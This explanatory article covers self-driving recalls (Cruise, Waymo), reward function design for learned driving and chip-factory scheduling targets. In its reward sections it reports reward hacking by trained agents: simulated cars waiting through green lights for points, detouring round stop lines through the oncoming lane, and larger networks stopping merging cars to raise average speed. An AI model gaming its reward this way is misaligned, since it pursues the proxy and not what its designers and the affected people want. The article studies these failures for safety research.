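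Both rules are reasonable. A car that has scraped another in passing, for example, shouldn't block a lane. But the software classified the collision with the woman on the ground as a side impact, so it followed the rule for clearing the lane.

The misclassification was a performance insufficiency. With perfect sensors, the car would have recognised a frontal impact and remained stopped. The rule was also weak because it relied on the environment assumption that the classification was correct. As with the remote worker's "No" in Austin, the rule should require strong evidence before the car moves, because pulling over wrongly could kill someone.

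Correct classification might not always be enough either. Under the two simplified rules, the car would also pull over after a real side impact that left a cyclist underneath it. The direction of the impact is a proxy for whether the car can move without hurting anyone. A more direct rule would keep the car still after any collision with a person until someone confirmed the person was clear of it. Cruise's actual rules used more than the direction of the impact, so they may have covered some of these cases.

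Cruise updated the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said a car with the update would have stayed stopped on 2 October. It did not say whether the update corrected the classification, changed the rule that relied on it, or both. If the update corrected only the classification, a car that misclassified another kind of collision could still have pulled over to the kerb with someone underneath. Cruise first installed the update on its supervised test cars. The company shut down before its driverless cars returned to the road, so they never ran it in traffic.

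### Once in 10 to 100 million miles

The recall covered 950 driving systems. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing its past driving data and simulating similar situations. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

Road testing would probably not find a fault this rare. According to the California State Assembly, companies with permits drove a little over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. If all those cars had had Cruise's fault, the chance of it recurring at least once that year would have been about 59% at the higher rate and 9% at the lower one. A large commercial fleet driving two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, would encounter it sooner, once every 5 to 50 weeks.

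Near misses don't help much in writing rules for what a car should do after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, covers 2,759 reports from the company. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five ended in a collision with one, and three of those caused injuries. The other 1,108 conflicts gave no evidence about whether a car should pull over or stay put, since that choice arises only after a collision.

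### A pole and a flooded road

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) concerns a crash with no person in it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix pulled over at low speed in an alley and drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo found that a car could hit a pole when four things were true together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
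2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Because of the fourth condition, a dustbin next to the pole might have prevented the crash.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do. A score like this lets a car drive over a plastic bag instead of braking for it. It is a proxy for whether the car has to avoid the object, and it was wrong for the pole. The driving software also depended on the false assumption that the map met Waymo's own specification, which called for a hard edge at such poles. The map lacked that edge.

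Waymo had updated the software on all 672 affected systems by 3 June and corrected their map by 6 June. Changing both is safer than changing either one, because the software should now avoid a pole even where the map is wrong, and the map should keep the car away from a pole whose danger the software underestimates.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water at any speed.

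Waymo does not give a cause for the defect. The simplest explanation is that no rule in the software required the car to stop when the water's depth was uncertain. The software may instead have ranked its rules wrongly. The defect affects only faster roads, where stopping in a lane is dangerous, so a rule against stopping there may have overridden the rule about water. In either case, better detection alone would not have fixed the defect.

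On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. The recall covered 3,791 systems. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, lists the restriction as an interim remedy while the final one is being developed. TTNews quotes Waymo as saying it is working on "additional software safeguards".

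### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, both before and after a recall meant to prevent this. The dates up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and later dates come from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time |
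| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | New software begins to reach the cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
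| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from all freeways in the state |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, 26E086 |

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first cause is an error of priority, as with the school buses. For example, a car that moves away from a slow truck into an empty lane may end up among road workers. The second is a limit of perception. For the cars in Phoenix, Waymo reported only that they had not recognised the closures.

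The June remedy dealt with both. It improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which helps even when a car is unsure. Waymo also began to track planned closures better and gave its remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. By 29 June, every Waymo car that could operate without a driver had the new software. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return at the end of July.

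The remedy was not sufficient. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in October and early November and three more afterward, a total of 11 in less than six weeks. The first recall followed 13 incidents in April and May. These counts don't show whether the rate per mile rose or fell, because the amount of freeway driving may have changed. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was still a large part of the problem. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

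On three of the days in the table, several cars made the mistake. One human driver may misread a row of cones that the next understands, but cars with identical software are likely to misread it in the same way. If seven cars make the mistake in one evening, the cause may therefore be one fault at one closure, and a month without incidents may only mean that no closure had that layout.

The California DMV ordered Waymo's autonomous vehicles off state freeways on 11 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Some reports instead give 17 November, the day the DMV announced the order. The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another on Interstate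 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The order applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall of 19 November concerned places where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers reports that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that Waymo had corrected this before it filed the recall. By 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was still keeping its cars off freeways.

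### Taking the situation out of the domain

Keeping cars off freeways or away from areas likely to flood narrows their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. This leaves the rules incomplete but keeps the cars out of situations where the missing rule matters.

The main advantage of restricting driving is speed. Waymo's flood restriction took effect on the day of the incident, but its first software for construction zones arrived four weeks after the cars entered the lanes in the Bay Area. A company can also restrict driving before it knows the cause. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the freeway restriction as the interim remedy while Waymo worked on the software. Cruise went as far as pausing all its driverless cars on 26 October 2023.

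A restriction works only if the car, or the people who run the fleet, can tell where the forbidden area begins. Waymo could not rely on excluding closed lanes, because its cars were bad at recognising them. The change of 6 November seems to have been an attempt to exclude a narrow area, and three days later three cars drove into closed lanes. Excluding whole freeways is much more reliable, because every freeway is on the map and the route planner can avoid it.

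The larger exclusion, keeping the cars off all freeways, takes more service away from passengers. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeways had been open to the cars in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. When Waymo added freeways in November 2025, some passengers could ride between San Francisco and San Jose for the first time, including to the San Jose airport, across a 260-square-mile network described in ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). A 75 km trip takes 45 minutes at an average of 100 km/h but an hour and 40 minutes at 45 km/h, so without freeways many passengers will prefer another way to travel.

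The restriction can also move risk elsewhere. A car that avoids the freeway spends more time on streets with junctions and pedestrians, and a passenger who decides against Waymo may drive instead. The net effect on safety depends on how dangerous those alternatives are.

Weather is harder to exclude than a type of road. Suppose heavy rain is forecast on 20 days a year and floods a certain road on one of them. If Waymo closes that road to its cars on all 20 days, 19 of the closures are unnecessary. The cars would also still need a rule about water, because a burst water main could flood the road on a dry day.

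Closing an area to automated vehicles at short notice requires a rule for those already inside. California's new regulations let officials order such closures temporarily during an emergency. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* specifies that no more vehicles may enter and that those inside must leave. A car near a fire then has to find a way out without crossing a hose or blocking a fire engine.

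California's restriction remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof of reliable responses to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can still collect examples of closures there.

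### Looking for rare cases in advance

Some of these situations were common. Every regular driver meets closed lanes, and heavy rain floods roads every year. Anyone could have put both on a list of things to test, and Paoletto notes that Waymo prepares its expansions with closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. Both are hard to cover fully because they vary so much. Cones can be far apart or knocked over, a sign can be missing, and a closure can begin beside a lane with a hazard in it. The June software presumably handled the closures Waymo had tested, but it failed at some in the autumn that were too different.

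The pole crash resulted from a combination of Waymo's four conditions. If each held independently in one of every 100 encounters with a pole, all four would coincide once in 100 million encounters. But the conditions tend to occur together, since alleys often have poles but no kerb, so the crash was more likely than that.

Simulation can test combinations of conditions systematically. Thirty conditions that are each either true or false have about a billion complete combinations, which is too many to run. But the pole crash needed only four conditions, and there are just 438,480 ways to choose four of the 30 and set each to true or false. Each simulated drive sets all 30 conditions and so covers 27,405 of these, which means a fairly small, well-chosen set of drives can cover them all. This method can reveal the pole crash only if someone has included a low damage score and a missing map edge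 among the 30 conditions.

For a case like Cruise's, engineers can start the simulation just before the critical moment. Suppose a person ends up on the ground in front of a car once every 5 million miles. If the car wrongly pulls over in 100 of 1,000 simulated cases, the fault would occur on real roads about once every 50 million miles. The estimate depends on how often the situation arises and on whether the simulator reproduces what the sensors detect when someone is lying against the bumper.

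Finding situations the rules don't cover depends partly on knowing where to start. Cruise searched for cases involving people on the ground after its car had hit one, and Uber replayed a crash that had already happened. A guided search like LawBreaker's can look for unknown failures, but LawBreaker's did only slightly better than random testing.

Finally, the test needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and that rule can have gaps too. In a simulation of the San Francisco incident, a test that only counts collisions would record one collision whether the car stayed put after hitting the woman or dragged her while pulling over.

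## Reward functions for learned driving

Some engineers let the car learn by practice instead of writing driving rules. In reinforcement learning, a program drives in a simulator, gets points after each step from a formula called the reward function, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more points. The engineers write only this formula, but the car can learn a bad habit if the formula leaves something out.

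*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on learned driving and examines ten of them closely, mostly with help from their authors. It develops eight checks for reward functions.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward pays for driving habits as well as results | At least 13 of 19 |
| Preferences | A drive that people consider worse scores higher | 7 of 9 |
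| Risk | Driving scores higher than parking despite an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The car earns points through unwanted behaviour | One clear case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about doesn't affect the score | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car drives well | 8 of 8 |
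| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning. Adjusting a reward by trial and error can miss problems. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the car for longer once they have settled on a reward, and the longer training can produce behaviour that nobody saw during the adjustments.

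### Points for good habits

A car that gets points only at its destination learns slowly, because at first it almost never arrives. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or steering straight. This can backfire when the rewarded behaviour is wrong for the situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The one clear loophole occurred in a racing game, where a car failed to take the best line round the track because its reward favoured the centre.

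In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe way to shape rewards, that is, to add extra points that guide learning. In its simplest form, the designer gives every position on the route a value, and the car gains or loses points equal to each change in that value. When the drive ends, for whatever reason, the value returns to its starting level. The extra points guide the car along the way but always add up to zero, so they don't change which drive has the highest total. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight clearly used shaping. None of the eight separated the extra points from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

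### Crashing or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. If a reward function gives one point per metre on a 1 km trip and deducts 100 points for a crash, crashing halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 and staying parked scores 0. Seven of the nine reward functions they could score had the same fault of scoring the crash above staying parked. One of these, from the 2017 paper that introduced the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gave about 1,003 points for a successful trip, 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked.

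Any penalty above 500 points puts the two drives in the right order, but it may still be far too small. The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, that happens when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash),

where G is the total score of a drive. With a crash penalty of C points, the example gives

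0 = 1,000p + (1 − p)(500 − C), so p/(1 − p) = (C − 500)/1,000.

The left side of the last equation is the number of successful trips per crash. Each covers 1 km, and the trip with the crash adds another half kilometre, so the distance per crash is

(C − 500)/1,000 + 0.5 = C/1,000 km.

If a car earns one point per metre, a crash penalty of C points cancels the reward for C metres of driving. With a penalty of 600 points, a car that crashes every 700 m scores better than a parked one. If driving should beat parking only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, the penalty has to be a billion points.

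The stricter of the two reward functions that passed the second check came from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which used 40 m trips. A successful trip scored −31, while a parked car scored −120 because it loses points for waiting. Under the reward formula, a crash scores about −2,342. (The review's appendix prints −516, but its final result matches −2,342.) Driving and staying parked therefore have the same average score if the car crashes once per 25 successful trips, or once every 1.02 km. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

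Human crash rates are an imperfect standard here because they don't show how much more often people would have to crash before they gave up driving. Knox and colleagues use them only as very rough bounds, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

Another suggestion is to express every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel is worth $1, driving is worth the same as staying parked when it causes one death per 11.6 million km. Someone would still have to set a dollar value for a frightening ride.

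### Why designers keep the penalty small

An untrained car might crash every 100 m. If it gains one point for each metre it drives and loses a billion for each crash, it loses an average of about 10 million points per metre. It soon learns to stand still, so it gets no more driving practice.

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the crash penalty gradually during training. If a car earns one point per metre and crashes every 100 m, the penalty must be below 100 points for driving to earn a net reward. Once the car manages 10 km between crashes, the penalty can rise to almost 10,000. The penalty eventually reaches its true value, so the car finishes training on the intended goal. They left testing this to others.

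Even then, crashes become so rare that the car has few to learn from. At one crash per million kilometres, 10,000 km of practice has about a 1% chance of including one. Very fast simulators reduce this problem. Gigaflow, a 2025 system, trains cars by self-play, practising in traffic made up of copies of themselves. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, enough for about 1,600 crashes at that rate.

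### Loopholes

A car can also collect points without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose a reward gives one point for each metre closer to a destination 1 km away and deducts nothing for moving away. A car driving in a circle with a radius of 10 m gets 20 m closer on one half of each lap, so it earns 20 points a lap. After 50 laps it has as many points as a car that completed the trip, and it can keep earning more. A simulated bicycle rode in circles for this reason in an experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998. Deducting points for moving away removes the reward for circling.

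Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that the reward function for Roach, an earlier learned driver, sometimes taught the car to wait through green lights. The car got points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car could collect more points by waiting for the next red light. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down as it approached green lights.

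Some loopholes are in the simulator rather than the score, a distinction made in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing a stop line on red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so cars learned to drive round it in the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. A larger penalty would only have made the detour more attractive. Fixing the problem requires either extending the line across the road or penalising cars for using the wrong lane.

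A more capable learner is more likely to find a loophole. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp and rewarded a high average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Small neural networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the ramp, which let the cars on the highway keep their speed. For example, if 20 cars are on the highway at 30 m/s and a merging car would slow everyone to 27 m/s, stopping that car raises the average to 20 × 30/21 = 28.6 m/s. But the journey times of the cars stuck on the ramp then grow without limit (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024).

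Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulators, which covered traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses and an Atari game. Five made the true result worse, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly as the network grew. A reward that works well with a small network may therefore fail with a larger one.

### Reward functions in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2021 count for newer papers, but some recent reward functions still fail the same checks. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the old faults. Some reward functions penalised a light bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, others rewarded progress in the wrong direction, and nine papers left out comfort. Knox and colleagues had already examined several of the reward functions, so the evidence is only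 partly new. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of points with a rulebook. They found no established way to validate a reward function except the eight checks, which people have to apply by hand.

Two newer designs are described in enough detail to calculate the scores. In CaRL, the car earns one point for each percent of the route, so the whole route is worth 100. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points it earns at the time. A collision ends the drive and deducts one point. Sisask and colleagues award 0.25 points for each waypoint, and their collision penalty grows with speed. The table uses a 1.5 km route for CaRL. For Sisask and colleagues, it uses their strictest setting at 36 km/h, with eight waypoints 50 m apart, and leaves out some very small terms.

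| Reward function | Success | Crash halfway | Parked | Distance per crash at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a 100-point penalty | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 100 m |
| CaRL | 100 | 49 | 0 | 15 m |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1 | 0 | 400 m |

Both rewards fail the third check. CaRL also fails the second, which the other reward passes at this setting. During training, Sisask and colleagues vary the collision penalty at random, so roughly half of the cars would score better by crashing halfway than by staying parked. They do this to fill the simulated roads with both careful and careless drivers.

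Jaeger and colleagues also kept their penalty small so that the car would start driving at all. Their reward does better on other checks. It depends mostly on results, and the car can't gain extra points by waiting at a green light because a route is worth only 100 points. In CARLA, their car had a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and 85% fewer collisions with other vehicles.

So a car can learn to drive much more safely with a reward that fails the third check. A car that crashes also loses the points for the rest of the route, and it can usually avoid the crash and still finish. The small penalty matters when the only safe choice is to give up. Halfway along the route, a CaRL car can still earn 50 points. If it could continue only by risking a crash, continuing would have a higher expected score than giving up unless the chance of a crash exceeded 50/51, or about 98%.

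Outcomes that the reward leaves out also cause problems. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for stopping. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to, and in 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

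A car trained with a reward that includes the right outcomes can still fail in unfamiliar traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, and a more complex one that also covered comfort and lane position. With either reward, the cars rarely crashed among copies of themselves but did much worse among simulated drivers that followed a standard model of human driving. The training had relied on a false assumption about how others drive.

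### Learning from recorded driving

Engineers can try to infer what people want from their behaviour instead of setting the rewards by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded driving and looks for a reward function that would score that driving highly. For example, if drivers consistently slow down near a school, the resulting reward function can favour a lower speed there despite the delay.

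Learning the reward function from data spares engineers from setting its weights by hand. In the traditional version, they still choose which factors can affect the reward, so the learned function ignores any they leave out. A neural network can learn without such a list, but Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to check the result without already knowing the right reward. They suggest applying their own checks to learned rewards too. Abouelazm and colleagues add that the method needs a lot of computing power and varied data.

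The learned reward can reproduce drivers' bad habits, such as following too closely, as can safe-distance parameters fitted to recorded traffic. Ordinary recordings also contain hardly any crashes, so they can't show how large the crash penalty should be, because careful driving is consistent with a penalty of either a million points or a billion.

Other methods keep a hand-written reward and use recordings to make the car drive more like a person. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for human-like behaviour, which comes from a model trained on human driving. This should make the car easier for others to predict. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses much less data. When cars practised on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut their rate of at-fault collisions in simulated traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%.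 Practising on 10,000 maps without any human data cut it to 3.2%.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score either one. To turn their answers into a reward, researchers usually assume that the probability of someone preferring drive A to drive B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the total reward. If A is 2 points ahead, people should choose it 88% of the time. The method then looks for the reward that best fits the answers.

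Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to correct a hand-written reward instead of learning a new one:

1. Train the cars with the current reward.
2. Compare their drives with those of a reference driver, who doesn't have to be very good.
3. Learn a correction from the answers and add it to the original reward.
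4. Repeat.

The method is meant to change the original reward only where it ranks two drives incorrectly, mainly by lowering the score of the worse drive. In the highway example, this means penalizing cars that block the ramp.

In the ramp test, the repaired reward did about as well as one learned from comparisons alone, but its results were more stable. Longer training didn't bring the loophole back, though it eventually made the results worse in a separate test on insulin doses. A computer that knew the true goal generated all the answers, so although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried noisier answers, the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people.

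People's comparisons of drives can close a loophole once someone sees it in a pair. They are much less useful for setting the crash penalty, because almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crash. Scoring the parked car 10 points higher already predicts that 99.995% of people will choose it, and scoring it a billion points higher predicts practically the same answers. To find out how much risk people accept, researchers would have to ask about chances, such as whether a faster trip is worth a one-in-a-million risk of a crash.

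### Learning from ratings

Waymo has published a dataset in which trained raters score possible plans for difficult situations. Its 4,021 recorded scenes, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), include debris, construction sites and cyclists losing control. Raters pick three different five-second paths for the car from a set of usually fewer than 12. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

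The rater feedback score measures how closely a car's plan matches a highly rated path. Xu and colleagues compare positions after three and five seconds. At 11 m/s or more, the plan may be up to 1 m to the side and 4 m ahead or behind after three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. Within these limits, it gets the path's full rating s. Outside them, it gets

s × 0.1^(e − 1),

where e is the larger of the two deviations, each divided by its limit. For example, a plan that is 1.5 m to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds gets 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 points. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it gets 10 there and averages 6.6. The best match among the three paths counts, and no plan scores below 4.

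Having raters score the car's plan fixes a problem with the usual measure, the average distance between the plan and the recorded driver's path. That measure penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the left if the driver passed it on the right, even when both are safe, whereas raters can approve both. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures across 19 systems.

But the ratings contain weights too. A path with a single safety fault gets 8 points, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. That is above the 6 points that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, which probably lowers the rating of most crashes.

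The minimum of 4 points also rewards taking dangerous risks. Suppose a car can't tell whether an object ahead is an empty bag or a child, and both are equally likely. Slowing down would score 6 in either case. Driving on would score 10 if the object is a bag, and raters would give it 0 if it is a child, for an average of 5. The minimum raises that 0 to 4, so driving on averages 7 and scores better than slowing down.

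This matters more now that researchers train cars on the score. Poutine, trained on the score, reached 7.986 in 2025, while AutoVLA, trained on distance from the recorded driver, reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reward, but the systems also used different data and prompts. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135, the best published result as of October 2026. Its driving model writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and a small trained controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the plan.

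The rater feedback score judges a plan without letting the car carry it out, because realistic simulation of the camera images would have required too many resources. Seo and Joa showed in another simulator that this kind of test can be misleading. They scored plans by their distance from the recorded drive, then let the car drive 300 scenes. Removing the written reasoning improved the plans' score by 3.3%, but at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. Their controller improved the score by 16.5% and reduced collisions to 7.

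## Scheduling targets in a chip factory

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to schedule production, and much of this work concerns chip factories. A bad choice there usually wastes time and money rather than killing people, but the score has to combine more goals than making progress and avoiding crashes.

### Choosing the next lot

Chip factories process silicon wafers in batches called lots. Whenever a machine becomes free, a dispatching rule picks the next lot from those waiting. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) uses SMT2020, a public simulation model of two factories with more than 1,000 machines each. Every product needs at least 500 steps and returns to the same machines many times, so nearly finished lots compete with new ones. The simulation assigns about 7.25 million steps a year, or one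 every four seconds.

Nobody can compute the best schedule for a problem of this size, and a breakdown could make it obsolete within minutes. Most factories therefore use simple rules, such as these three:

- First in, first out picks the lot that has waited longest.
- Shortest processing time picks the lot with the quickest next step.
- Critical ratio divides the time left until a lot's due date by the time it still needs, and picks the lowest result. A lot that is due in 6 days and needs 5 (ratio 1.2) goes before one that is due in 20 days and needs 10 (ratio 2).

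The choice matters because lots spend most of their time waiting. In one of the SMT2020 factories, an ordinary lot needs at least 17 days to complete all its steps, but takes 71 under the critical-ratio rule. Shortening the wait for one lot often lengthens it for another, and the factory's goals conflict in other ways too.

| Goal | Possible cost |
|---|---|
| High output | Lots with slow steps wait longer |
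| Short cycle time (from release to completion) | Some machines stand idle |
| Meeting due dates | Machines change their set-up more often |
| Few set-up changes | Lots that need another set-up become late |
| Short waits between sensitive steps | A machine has to stay free for a lot that is about to arrive |
| Low energy use | Lots wait until a furnace is full |
| High quality | Inspections take up time |

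### A busy machine that adds nothing

Chip-making machines are expensive, so an obvious target is utilisation, the share of time they spend working. Suppose machine A makes 10 parts an hour and passes them to machine B, which can process 6 an hour. If A works for a full eight hours, it makes 80 parts and B finishes 48. The other 32 are left in a queue, and the last of them waits 5 hours and 20 minutes. If A had made only 6 parts an hour, it would have been busy 60% of the time and B would still have finished 48.

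Little's law connects the queue with the wait. In a system that is stable over the long run,

L = λW,

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is the average time each one spends there. If A slows down to 6 parts an hour after the first day, the queue stops growing but stays at 32. Every later part then also waits 32/6 hours, until someone stops A long enough for B to catch up. The same law applies to a whole factory. If it starts 50 lots a day and each takes 70 days, it has 3,500 lots in progress. Cutting the cycle time to 50 days would reduce this to 2,500.

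High utilisation causes waiting even if every machine can keep up on average, because arrivals and processing times vary. A standard approximation for the average wait at one machine is

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) · (c_a² + c_s²)/2 · τ.

Here ρ is utilisation, τ is the average processing time, and c_a and c_s measure how much arrival and processing times vary. With τ = 1 hour and c_a and c_s both equal to 1, the wait is 4 hours at 80% utilisation, 9 hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%.

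Utilisation is still a good proxy for output at the bottleneck. Each hour B is idle means six fewer parts, while A can pause without reducing output as long as B has a queue. But in a chip factory the bottleneck moves when a machine fails or the product mix changes, so a target for one machine soon becomes outdated.

### Utilisation as a reward

Rewarding busy machines works well when the amount of work is fixed. In *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021) trained a scheduler on standard problems with 30 jobs and 20 machines. They wanted it to finish all the jobs as early as possible, but instead of rewarding only the result, they gave it points at each step for the length of the operations it scheduled and subtracted points for the time machines stood idle.

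They describe this reward as closely related to the finishing time. If idle time counts until the last job is done, the two are in fact equivalent. Let P be the total processing time, I the total idle time, m the number of machines and C the finishing time. Each machine is either working or idle until C, so P + I = mC. The total reward is

P − I = 2P − mC.

P and m are fixed, so the only way to raise the reward is to finish earlier. On one set of ten problems, the average finishing time was 2,203 time units, compared with 2,449 for the better of two dispatching rules. OR-Tools, a conventional optimisation program, reached 2,058.

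In a running factory, new work keeps arriving and P is not fixed, so a scheduler could keep machines busy by building up queues. *Optimization of global production scheduling with deep reinforcement learning* (Waschneck, Reichstaller and colleagues, 2018), an early experiment with the chipmaker Infineon, rewarded utilisation in a small simulated factory but avoided this problem by keeping the number of lots in progress almost constant. By Little's law, any increase in output then also shortens the average cycle time.

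After two days of training, the learned scheduler roughly matched rules written by experts. Utilisation was 62%, 83% and 94% in three scenarios, compared with 61%, 83% and 96% for the rules. The expert rules also took due dates into account, but the comparison covered only utilisation, so it doesn't show whether the learned scheduler finished more lots late. Waschneck, Reichstaller and Belzner reported promising results for other targets in a companion paper.

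A much larger experiment used data from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, wanted higher output and utilisation. They first trained schedulers on records of random dispatching, with penalties for long processing times, idle machines and delays that could let wafers corrode. They then continued training in a simulator, where the reward depended on changes in the number of wafers that moved on to their next step and in the average utilisation of all machines. The best scheduler raised throughput by 20.7% over first in, first out. Shortest processing time, a rule that needs no training, raised it by 13.9%.

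Average utilisation and the number of completed steps can both rise without any gain in finished products. When A works at full speed instead of 60%, average utilisation rises from 80% to 100% and completed steps rise from 96 to 128, but B still finishes only 48 parts.

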